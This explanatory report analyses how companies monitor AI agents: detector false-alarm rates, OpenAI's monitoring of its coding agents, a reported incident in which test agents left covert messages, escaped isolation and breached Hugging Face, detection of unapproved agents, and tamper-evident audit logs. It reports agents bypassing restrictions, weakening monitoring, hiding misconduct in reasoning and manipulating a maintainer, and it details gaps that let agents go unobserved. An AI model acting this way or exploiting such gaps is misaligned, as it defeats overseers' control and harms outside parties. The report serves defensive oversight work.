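| | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two independent detectors in sequence | about 8 | about 100 | 7.5% |

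If the million sessions cover 100 days and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the first detector alone creates about 17 hours of work a day. Adding the second detector reduces the alarms to about one a day. Together, the detectors miss about one more incident than the first detector alone, and they never recover a session that the first detector missed.

Independence is doubtful because both detectors read the same session, and what confuses one may confuse the other. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from the company's security staff, who use agents to test its defences. Their tests look like attacks, so a second reviewer without the staff's schedule would probably flag them all again. If it still flags 1% of the other 8,000, 2,080 false alarms remain instead of 100. Correlated errors can also hide incidents. If an agent describes a harmful action as routine maintenance,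 two reviewers that accept the description will both let the action through.

Using different models helps somewhat. When a reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that a scheming model might not report itself, the OpenAI author replied that different monitors, including older models, review every session several times. But models from the same company may share training data and blind spots, so giving the second stage different evidence is likely to help more. If the first reviewer reads the conversation, the second could check the mail server's log or the list of authorised security tests, which the agent's wording can't influence.

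A company also has to measure how often its detector catches harmful sessions and how often it flags good ones. People who didn't build the detector could stage 200 harmful sessions and hide them among ordinary ones. If the detector catches 180, it probably catches between 85% and 93% of attacks of that kind, though real attacks may be of a different kind. To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags at most one good session in 10,000, the company would have to run it on about 30,000 good sessions without a false alarm.

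### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

The largest published example of after-the-fact review is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026, OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of this traffic. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Tarre reports that the model reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigned it a category and severity, and sent suspicious cases to people.

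In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity. Besides the encoded commands, the monitor caught agents that called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

The number of alerts was manageable, at about seven a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would have produced at least 100,000 alerts on ten million sessions. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false, OpenAI's false-alarm rate at that severity would have been about a hundredth of that 1%, or lower. A language model can therefore read sessions on this scale without overwhelming its human reviewers with alerts.

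OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor missed in real traffic. It notes that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own, along with others they had not. But this is an easy test, as a reader of the LessWrong post objected, because employees tend to notice conspicuous failures.

The missing traffic may also matter more than its size suggests. In March OpenAI estimated it at less than 0.1%, mostly from bespoke or local setups. That is up to 10,000 sessions in ten million, and such setups are a likely place for unusual behaviour. The gap may have been larger later in the year. METR and Redwood Research, two AI-safety research organisations, tested the monitoring system between July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's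 *OpenAI* (2026). Their test was a pilot that did not assess later changes, and OpenAI could withhold confidential details from the published summary. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened parts of its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### The layered system of October 2026

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the four layers of an expanded system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes as it runs. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. In the second layer, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating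 agent in the third layer reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth automated check compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

This design deals with some of the weaknesses of two similar detectors in sequence, because its layers read different things and the last one uses evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample is useful for finding faults that happen often. If the probes missed 60 sessions with the same fault, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one, compared with 5% if they missed a single session.

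*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes similar systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which start with probes that use little compute and pass doubtful cases to a language model. But they are designed to detect people misusing a model, not agents misbehaving on their own.

False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use the results. Diario TI reports that only alerts from training OpenAI's most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on its sibling models Terra and Luna, but OpenAI says it tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI's account does not include detection rates.

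A company that copies its own traffic usually has less information than OpenAI's reviewers, who read the agent's full reasoning (the text a model writes before it acts), or the probes, which read activity that exists only on the machines running the model. Losing the reasoning probably matters more. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitoring a model's reasoning is more effective in practical settings than monitoring its actions alone, and that most advanced models can be monitored this way fairly well but not perfectly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that this advantage may be fragile, because changes in training could make reasoning less informative. In October 2026 OpenAI cited its earlier work in which agents learned to hide misconduct in their reasoning when revealing it reduced their reward, and said that some advanced models now have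 more control over what their reasoning reveals.

The value of the probes is less certain. *Rogue AI Agents* questions whether signals from inside a model add anything useful to watching what it does. OpenAI's internal coding traffic, the closest match to what an ordinary company would monitor, is sent directly to the model that reads conversations, without probes. A company can copy that part of the design, although its reviewer will often have to judge the agent without seeing its reasoning.

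OpenAI offers some customers part of its monitoring as a service. A version of the system monitors external tool use by OpenAI's most capable models in cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have its alerts sent to their security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases. The service covers tool requests made through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not an older one, and it has less context when a customer does not let OpenAI retain data.

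### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Instead they left each other messages on an internal server for software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the incident in detail. By then its monitoring had detected signs of trouble several times.

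| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the package server in this way in June |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and its message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
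| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure the night before | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Responders stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test and OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. That is true of the breach itself, but the failure with the earlier signals was different. People received alerts, investigated them and found the message board, yet let the testing continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face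 breach* highlights the same sequence of dates.

OpenAI's report partly explains this by saying that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have taken the network scanning for an expected result, since it is normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticises the report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or a clear rule for stopping.

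Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these tests. But the agents' sessions had been stored, and after the incident OpenAI used models to review millions of records from training and testing. The review showed that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training, and that its improper exchanges with other agents had become more serious.

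The stored records also showed which tasks had led agents to the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Long sessions without progress are easy to count, and a company could send them to a reviewer first.

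Reading sessions one at a time would still have been a poor way to discover the message board, because a single agent's note on a package server might look like a stray file. Searching across sessions for places where one agent writes and an unrelated agent later reads would have shown the pattern much more clearly. That search would also have returned shared folders that agents are meant to use, so the analyst would have needed a list of those to exclude.

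### The replay and a live detection

In its August report, OpenAI claimed that the monitors it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, it reported that it had replayed the recorded activity with the improved monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services".

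That belief is hard to reconcile with the timeline in the August report. The agents reached an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face machine came more than 76 hours later, on 11 July. An alert only a little more than 30 hours before the breach would have arrived late on 9 July, when the agents had already been running code in another organisation's cloud application for about half a day. OpenAI may have counted from a different event, or "more than 30 hours" may be a very cautious way to describe three days. Either way, the replay supports the claim about Hugging Face better than the claim about all outside services.

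The more serious objection is that OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident and then tested them on it. Its engineers knew what the agents had done and could have kept adjusting the system until it raised the alarm. A rule that flagged every mention of that package server would also have passed the test, but it would have been useless against a different escape. OpenAI concedes that hindsight helped its retrospective reviews recognise this type of behaviour. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The published result also omits how many false alarms the monitors would have raised on other tests that week. Staff had already judged one real alert harmless and might have dismissed another, particularly if it was one of many.

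The replay shows that the recorded activity contained enough evidence for an early alert, but it is weak evidence about whether the monitor would catch the next incident. A fairer test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on an incident its engineers had never studied, mixed in with ordinary sessions.

A case in September 2026 came closer to that. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The team could investigate while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models.

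The September detection is better evidence than the replay because nobody could have tuned the monitors to an event that had not happened. But the escape resembled the July incident that had prompted OpenAI to improve the monitors, so detecting it doesn't show that they would catch a slow leak of customer data. It is also only one case, and a monitor that catches one escape in five would have had a 20% chance of catching it. OpenAI can report the escapes it missed only if it finds out about them some other way.

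## What the copy does not contain

NEOX Networks, the packet-capture vendor, argues that the network can be an "independent source of truth" about AI agents, because it records what an agent did and not just what the agent's own logs claim. There is something to this, since an attacker who takes over an agent can falsify its logs but not a packet that a mirror has already copied. The argument rests on four assumptions:

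- An agent has to communicate in order to act.
- Its communication passes the capture point.
- The copy is complete and readable.
- The messages show what the agent did.

All four nearly hold for the support agent, which runs on the company's own server and does everything through a model and two tool servers. They are much less reliable for a coding agent on a laptop, an agent in a vendor's cloud, or an agent the company doesn't know about.

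One incident that NEOX Networks cites only partly supports its argument. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards for a test. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, created fake identities and tried to influence a maintainer, until a human reviewer blocked the contribution. Each step needed a network connection, so a mirror could have copied all the traffic involved. But the agent also used Tor, which wraps traffic in several layers of encryption and relays it through other people's machines. Even a proxy that decrypts TLS would have recorded only the Tor traffic's ciphertext and the address of the first relay.

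### Actions that stay on the machine

Coding agents work mostly on files, and reading, changing or deleting a file on the local disk produces no network traffic. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes what coding agents did on more than 1,100 of the company's own machines. In two months Elastic, which sells log-search software, recorded over 13 million events, and file reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one. One shell command can trigger several events, so the title overstates the number of tool calls and the ratio is only approximate.

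When the model runs at an outside provider, a copy of the model traffic covers much of the agent's local work, but only as the agent reports it. The agent normally sends the model the text of each file it has read, and the model's reply contains the edit to make. If a malicious plug-in read fifty other files without adding them to the conversation, the model traffic would not show it.

Many MCP servers also run on the agent's own machine. The agent starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text streams that programs use to read and print. These messages never reach the network, so a packet mirror does not capture them. Hooks on a TLS library miss them too, because nothing encrypts them. If the local server then contacts an outside service, the mirror records that connection but not the tool call that caused it.

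If the model is local, the agent's requests to it also stay on the machine. Programs such as Ollama run a model on the user's computer and answer on a local port, so they generate no external traffic, as Canale and Soulis point out. An agent with a local model and local tools could rewrite a whole code repository without sending a packet that a mirror could copy.

The assumption that an agent must communicate to do harm therefore holds more often for leaks than for damage. An agent can't leak a customer's record to an outsider without sending something over a network, unless a person carries the record out on a disk, but it can delete every file on a laptop without sending anything.

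### Traffic that takes another route

A laptop spends much of its time outside the company's network. When a developer works from home, the coding agent's requests go straight from the home router to the model provider, and the company's packet mirror receives nothing. A proxy client on the laptop can send the traffic through the company, but someone has to install it and keep it running.

Other agents never run on the company's machines. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment, so the company's network carries little more than the employee's request and the finished work. Similarly, a customer can use Google's *Interactions API* to start an agent such as Deep Research with a single request and leave it running in the background. The agent's searches go out from Google's servers. Google gives the customer a useful record of the agent's steps,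 including server-side tool calls and their results, but not a copy of the traffic.

Unapproved agents are harder to monitor because the company has not set up any capture for them. Elastic found its staff using more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Before it collected these records, its list included only the servers people remembered to mention.

A company can search its network records for connections to known AI services, but the destination may have an unfamiliar name. Canale and Soulis describe several routes from an agent to a model, including aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resell hundreds of models through one interface, and relays, which offer a provider's interface under another domain. Microsoft's tool for discovering cloud applications can find only those in its catalogue of more than 31,000. Encrypted Client Hello, a recent addition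 to TLS, encrypts the server's name, although DNS queries and IP addresses may still reveal it. Even when the name is visible and familiar, an encrypted connection to a model provider looks much the same whether an approved application or a private script opened it.

### A test of finding unapproved agents on Windows

In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested whether software on the laptop itself could find such agents. Security products often recognise unknown malware by its behaviour, and an agent seems to have distinctive behaviour too, since it keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that ordinary software does the same. They describe what a program *p* leaves for an observer as a pair,

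*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)),

where *β* is behaviour, such as which processes start which others and when they connect, and *ι* is identity, such as the name of the program and of the service it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). In practice, a twin is the same program talking to a non-AI service. A detector that uses only *β* must give both the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on its twin.

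Canale and Soulis's test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves (such as an MCP server running alone), and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell they kept open. Three of the benign workloads were twins of the agents, running the same scripts against two package registries and a Microsoft business service. The others included routine developer tasks such as installing packages and compiling code. Everything ran on one laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator.

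They compared their own program, Agent Detector, with two rules that look only at behaviour. One rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, that has a connection on the usual port for encrypted web traffic and has started a shell. The broader rule flags any program that meets both conditions. Agent Detector first checks whether a program is using a model, by comparing its connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services or by looking for signs such as a local model's port. It considers whether the program runs commands only after establishing that the program uses a model. The table shows the outcome in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

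| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules missed the agent with a local model and an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. They were certain to raise false alarms on the twins, because Canale and Soulis built the twins to match the agents in everything the rules test. The other false alarms are more informative. Both rules flagged the installation of an ordinary software package. On the test laptop, the any-program rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, so a company that used it would constantly interrupt its developers.

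Agent Detector's perfect score is based on limited evidence. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that five of the test cases no longer test anything new, because they corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for precision is 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 39% to 91% for the interpreter rule, so the two overlap. The study shows which kinds of evidence fail on which kinds of agent, but it can't provide detection rates for a real company. It also leaves open whether a better behavioural detector could work. Real agents stream replies from a model and act when a reply ends, so a detector that measured this timing might distinguish them from ordinary scripts.

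Agent Detector takes a snapshot, normally once an hour, so it can miss agents that are active only part of the time. Canale and Soulis tested it on an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector found the agent in 15 of 40 scans (37.5%) made at random intervals. The longer an agent works, the more likely hourly scans are to find it. If it runs for eight hours and the scans are independent, eight hourly scans have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.625^8) of finding it at least once. If it runs for ten minutes a day, the chance on any given day is about 6%.

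Those figures apply to a provider with its own range of network addresses. Other providers share addresses with unrelated services, and Agent Detector recognises connections to them only while the name lookup is still in the Windows DNS cache. When the researchers kept 12 such connections open for six minutes, the detector recognised none of them after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. An hourly scan is therefore likely to miss an agent that holds one connection open all afternoon.

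It missed three more agents entirely. One ran for only five seconds, one used a relay whose address was written into its code, and one ran inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. The host's process and connection lists do not include anything inside that virtual machine. A packet mirror on the office network could still record the WSL agent's connection, but not which program opened it.

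### Reasoning that the customer can't read

A gateway that logs every byte still misses some of what the model wrote, because the large providers withhold the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A customer can get a summary, which a different model writes. On the newest models, the summary field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary.

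The full reasoning travels through the company's network in encrypted form. Anthropic puts it in a field called `signature`, which the agent must send back unchanged with each tool result so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and the model can continue its reasoning. A complete mirror may therefore hold several copies of the reasoning that no one at the company can read. Moving the capture point gets around TLS but not this encryption, because the provider encrypts the reasoning before sending it.

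OpenAI similarly does not expose raw reasoning and includes a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. Each reply includes the number of reasoning tokens the model produced. In the documentation's example, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer can read about a seventh of what the model wrote. Buying a model through a reseller does not change this. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted original, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

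A company that wants summaries of an agent's reasoning has to request them before an incident, because the setting applies to each request individually. It can't rely on asking the agent to write out its internal reasoning in ordinary answers instead, because several recent Claude models may refuse. Anthropic is also testing short progress updates that some models write between tool calls, which the company running the agent can log in plain text.

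Because of this gap, the copy shows what an agent did better than why it did it. If the support agent obeyed the instruction hidden in the customer's ticket, the copied messages would show what the ticket contained, what the agent sent and who received it. They would make the hidden instruction the likely cause, but they couldn't rule out that the model confused two addresses. A summary of the model's reasoning might settle the question, although the reasoning itself may leave out misconduct. The company needs the recipient's address more than the model's reasons to contain the leak, but the reasons matter more for preventing another.

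### Conversations that the provider stores

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes two ways for an agent to refer to a stored conversation instead of resending it. Each request can include either the identifier of the previous response or a permanent identifier for the whole conversation. Google's interface works like the first, using the identifier of the previous interaction. With any of these methods, a copied request may contain only the latest tool result and an identifier.

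This is harmless if the company has copied every request and reply since the conversation began, because software can use the identifiers to reassemble it. But the conversation may have begun somewhere else. OpenAI advertises that a stored conversation can continue across sessions and devices. If an employee starts one on a laptop at home and an agent on the company's server continues it, the server's traffic includes none of the earlier conversation.

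Each request repeats some of the context. Google's customers must resend the tool definitions and standing instructions every time, so a copy of any later request includes them. At OpenAI, top-level instructions apply only to the request that carries them, but a developer's message at the start of the conversation stays in the stored history and may never appear in the traffic again.

The company can fetch the missing part from the provider if it acts in time.

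| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores by default | Each response | Each interaction, including the user's input |
| How long | 30 days; no 30-day limit for items in a stored conversation | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day on the free tier |
| What the customer can change | Turn off storage of responses | Turn off storage, delete interactions, or choose 7, 14, 28 or 55 days on the paid tier |

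An investigator who starts eight weeks after a run will miss Google's record by a day and an ordinary OpenAI response by almost four weeks. Google also lets software that has a stored interaction's identifier delete that interaction. An agent that makes these requests normally has both the identifier and the company's key, so an attacker who controlled the agent could probably erase its history at the provider. The attacker could not erase the company's own copy that way, so the company has good reason to record both directions of the traffic from the beginning, even when the provider keeps everything.

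### Requests, effects and permission

In the support run, message 8 shows that the mail server accepted the e-mail. The customer may still never see it, because her provider could reject it a minute later or file it as spam. A tool's result describes what the tool did, and that description can be wrong or vague. If an agent asks a billing tool to apply a discount to "all affected customers" and the tool returns "done", the copied messages don't show how many accounts it changed, but the billing system's own log does. Such a log is even more important when the effect comes later, as with the scheduled task described earlier.

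The copy also may not show whether an agent or a person acted. On a developer's laptop, a coding agent runs commands under the developer's account, inside programs the developer started. Elastic points out that security software on the machine can't distinguish these commands from ones the developer typed. A packet mirror also can't distinguish the agent's connections to a server from the developer's.

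The message often doesn't show whether the action was allowed. Suppose the support agent refunds two customers $900 each. A manager approved one refund over the phone, and nobody approved the other. The two tool requests have the same form, credential and amount, so any detector that reads only these requests has to treat them alike, as in the argument about behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about unapproved software, where what matters is whether the company has authorised the tool, which watching the tool cannot reveal.

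A company can make permission easier to check by requiring an approval number as one of the tool's arguments, so that the number appears in the copied request. An investigator would still need to look it up in the system where managers record approvals, because the agent could have invented it.

### Which other records fill the gaps

To monitor an agent's actions on a laptop, the company needs records from the laptop. Elastic collected them with Cursor's hooks, which run an outside program at set points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. A script of about 280 lines approves every action and logs the command, the file's path or the MCP server's name. It deliberately leaves out prompts, file contents and replies, which helped Elastic get its developers to accept it.

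Hooks are self-reported telemetry, although Elastic calls such a recorder "the only honest witness". Cursor controls when the script runs and what data it receives. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the user can alter the log before Elastic collects it. On Linux machines, where Elastic distributes the hooks through its Cursor business account, a developer who logs in with a personal account leaves no record. Hooks can also fail without tampering. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so after the rollout Elastic's deployment tool reported success on every machine while no data arrived. Elastic had to get people to restart Cursor.

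Records from the operating system don't depend on the agent's cooperation. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon can log each process that starts, and each connection and DNS lookup with the process that made it. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags any program that looks up an AI service and then starts a shell. Because the logging is continuous, it should catch the five-second agent that their scans missed, but they did not test this.

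Identity logs can show whose authority an agent was using. In Microsoft's cloud, each managed agent gets its own directory identity, with named owners and a sign-in log (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*). Microsoft's security software can also monitor four coding agents on users' machines, mostly through the agents' hooks, though this feature was available only in beta in November 2026. An unapproved agent has no identity of its own and signs in as the employee who runs it, so its log entries look like the employee's.

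| Gap in the copied traffic | Extra source | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| File edits, commands and local MCP servers | Endpoint records: operating-system logs or the agent's hooks | The content of messages, and anything done after someone disables the recorder |
| Local models | Endpoint records, or the local model server's own log | Conversations, if the server doesn't log them |
| Laptops away from the company's network | Endpoint records, or a proxy client on the laptop | Personal devices |
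| Agents in a vendor's cloud and tools that a provider runs | Provider exports | Whatever the vendor doesn't record or share |
| Unapproved agents and unfamiliar relays | Endpoint records; identity logs and tool-side logs for the company systems they use | Agents on personal devices that never touch a company system |
| Earlier parts of a conversation stored by the provider | Provider exports | Text that the provider has deleted or never stored |
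| Hidden reasoning | Provider summaries, if the agent requested them | The reasoning itself |
| Effects of a tool call | Tool-side logs, such as those of the mail server or database | Effects in other companies' systems |
| Permission for an action | Identity logs and approval records | Approvals that nobody wrote down |

A company can't obtain the raw reasoning of OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted models from any of these sources. If that text is essential for a task, the company has to use another model, such as an open-weight model on its own servers, where it can log everything the model writes. The company also can't independently check what a vendor's cloud agent did on the vendor's machines. It can compare the vendor's export with the logs of its own systems that the agent touched, but it has to take the rest on trust. It should settle what the export contains before it buys the agent.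 If an employee pastes company data into an agent at home, using a personal computer and a personal account, the company has at most a record that the employee opened the data.

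## Keeping the copy as an audit trail

Suppose a customer complains that the support agent e-mailed her record to a stranger. The company checks its logs and replies that the agent sent one e-mail, to her. She has little reason to believe this, because the company wrote the logs, stores them and could have edited them since. Her lawyer would want to know whether the logs include every e-mail the agent sent, whether they show the recipient and the text, and whether anyone has changed them. A log becomes an audit trail when an outsider can answer those questions without trusting the company.

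### Coverage and fidelity

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how much a record contains. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Reconstructing an action requires certain fields, and record fidelity is the share of those fields that survive in the record, averaged over the recorded actions.

Suppose an agent makes 10 database calls and the log contains 9 of them. Six entries include the arguments and the result, and the other three show only that a call took place. Coverage is 9/10, or 0.9. If an auditor needs only the arguments and the result, six entries score 1 and three score 0, so fidelity is 6/9, or about 0.67. The auditor can reconstruct six of the ten calls, although a vendor could truthfully advertise that its log captures 90% of them.

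Fidelity depends heavily on the list of required fields. If the auditor also requires the tool's name, which all nine entries contain, the three poor entries score a third each and fidelity rises to 7/9, or 0.78, although the log is no better. The company should therefore settle the list before it measures fidelity. The average also weights every field equally, so an e-mail entry that lacks only the recipient may score well, even though an investigator looking into a suspected leak needs the recipient first.

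The company can't calculate coverage from the copy alone, because nine entries don't show that there was a tenth call. It also needs a count from another source, such as the database's log. Packet loss, bypassed gateways and the other causes described earlier lower coverage, while size limits and logs without message bodies lower fidelity.

A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If every refund above $500 needs a manager's approval and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether those refunds complied, even if the log is otherwise complete. Nian and colleagues therefore treat "undecidable" as a separate outcome from "comply" and "violate". They also want the record to show blocked attempts and retries, because an e-mail that looks routine may be the agent's second try, reworded after a policy check stopped the first.

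Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. Copied traffic can fill only some of them.

| Field | What it records | What a copy of the support run contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Messages 2 and 6 |
| Policy evaluation | Which checks ran and what they decided | Nothing, unless a separate service ran the checks and its traffic passed the capture point |
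| Human approval | Who approved the action, and when | Nothing, unless the approval travelled in a copied message |
| Execution | The request that actually ran | Messages 3 and 7 |
| Effects | What changed | The tools' replies in messages 4 and 8, but no later effects |
| Context | The documents and earlier results the agent used, and whether it ran in a test or live system | The text in messages 1, 5 and 9; often only an address to identify the system |
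| Code version | Hashes of the agent and its tools | Nothing |
| Delegation | Who asked the agent to act | Only what the requests include |

A complete mirror gives good evidence of what the agent requested and received, but the company has to add approvals and software versions from other records and link them to the right session.

### The evidence about existing systems

Nian and colleagues ran a security scanner on six open-source agent projects as a substitute for measuring coverage or fidelity on a real system. The scanner reported 617 problems and classed 269 as critical, though only 134 of the 617 were in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

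Nian and colleagues argue that such a tool can't produce trustworthy records. This claim is too strong, because a gateway can log a dangerous command completely even if the tool runs it without any check. The findings are still somewhat relevant, since insecure software makes it easier for an attacker to reach the logs, but they don't show what share of an agent's actions an auditor could reconstruct. The team also built the scanner and examined no commercial products.

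In their review of earlier work, they found that only two approaches protected records against undetected changes, and none met all the conditions they set for an audit. That suggests researchers and tool builders have mostly designed records for people who already trust the operator.

### A chain of three records

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, as in this example with shortened hashes:

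| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looked up the customer | None | a41f |
| 2 | Agent e-mailed her record to a stranger | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Agent closed the ticket | 7c09 | e5b2 |

Suppose an employee edits record 2 so that it names the customer as the recipient. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, 19d3, but record 3 still contains 7c09. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the mismatch. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 1 would also break the chain.

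But the employee can repair the chain if he can write to the whole log. He puts 19d3 into record 3, which changes that record's own hash from e5b2. The three records are now consistent again, and the forgery is detectable only if someone else kept a copy of e5b2. One hash is enough to protect everything that came before it, but it has to be stored where the employee can't change it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a plain hash chain by editing or deleting records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last record, because no later record contained that record's hash. The simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later hashes, because the chain would have exposed none of the changes if it had.

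Signing the records helps an outsider confirm which system produced them. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels of log protection, above hash chains, append-only logs and unprotected logs. But if the company holds the signing key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so a signature is of limited use in a dispute with the company.

None of these methods can show that the log was complete or correct when it was recorded. If the mirror dropped message 7, the recorder would chain message 6 to message 8 and the hashes would still match. If the mail tool reported that it had sent an e-mail when it had not, the chain would preserve the false report.

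### Anchoring hashes outside the company

Agent Flight Recorder keeps the necessary outside copy on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. The recorder collects 100 records into a batch and hashes them in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree and the final hash its root. The recorder combines the root with the value it published for the previous batch,

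*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, and publishes *R*ₜ. A missing batch then leaves a visible break.

To prove that a record belongs to a batch, the company gives an outsider the record, about seven other hashes from the tree and the previous batch's value. The outsider recomputes *R*ₜ and compares it with the published value. The blockchain never receives message text.

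Anchoring can also expose a company that keeps two versions of the same history, one for its customer and one for the regulator. Each version is consistent by itself, so checking only one doesn't reveal the split. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such a split at ten positions and detected all ten using the published values, but detected none with anchoring switched off.

Recording adds little overhead on the company's own machines. Each event took a median of 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the transaction. The tests used a single machine and mostly synthetic events, so a company with large tool results can expect to store much more per event.

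The fees depend on the blockchain. Publishing 1,000 batches, enough for 100,000 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, one of the largest public blockchains, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation but assumed the fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, so the true cost will vary.

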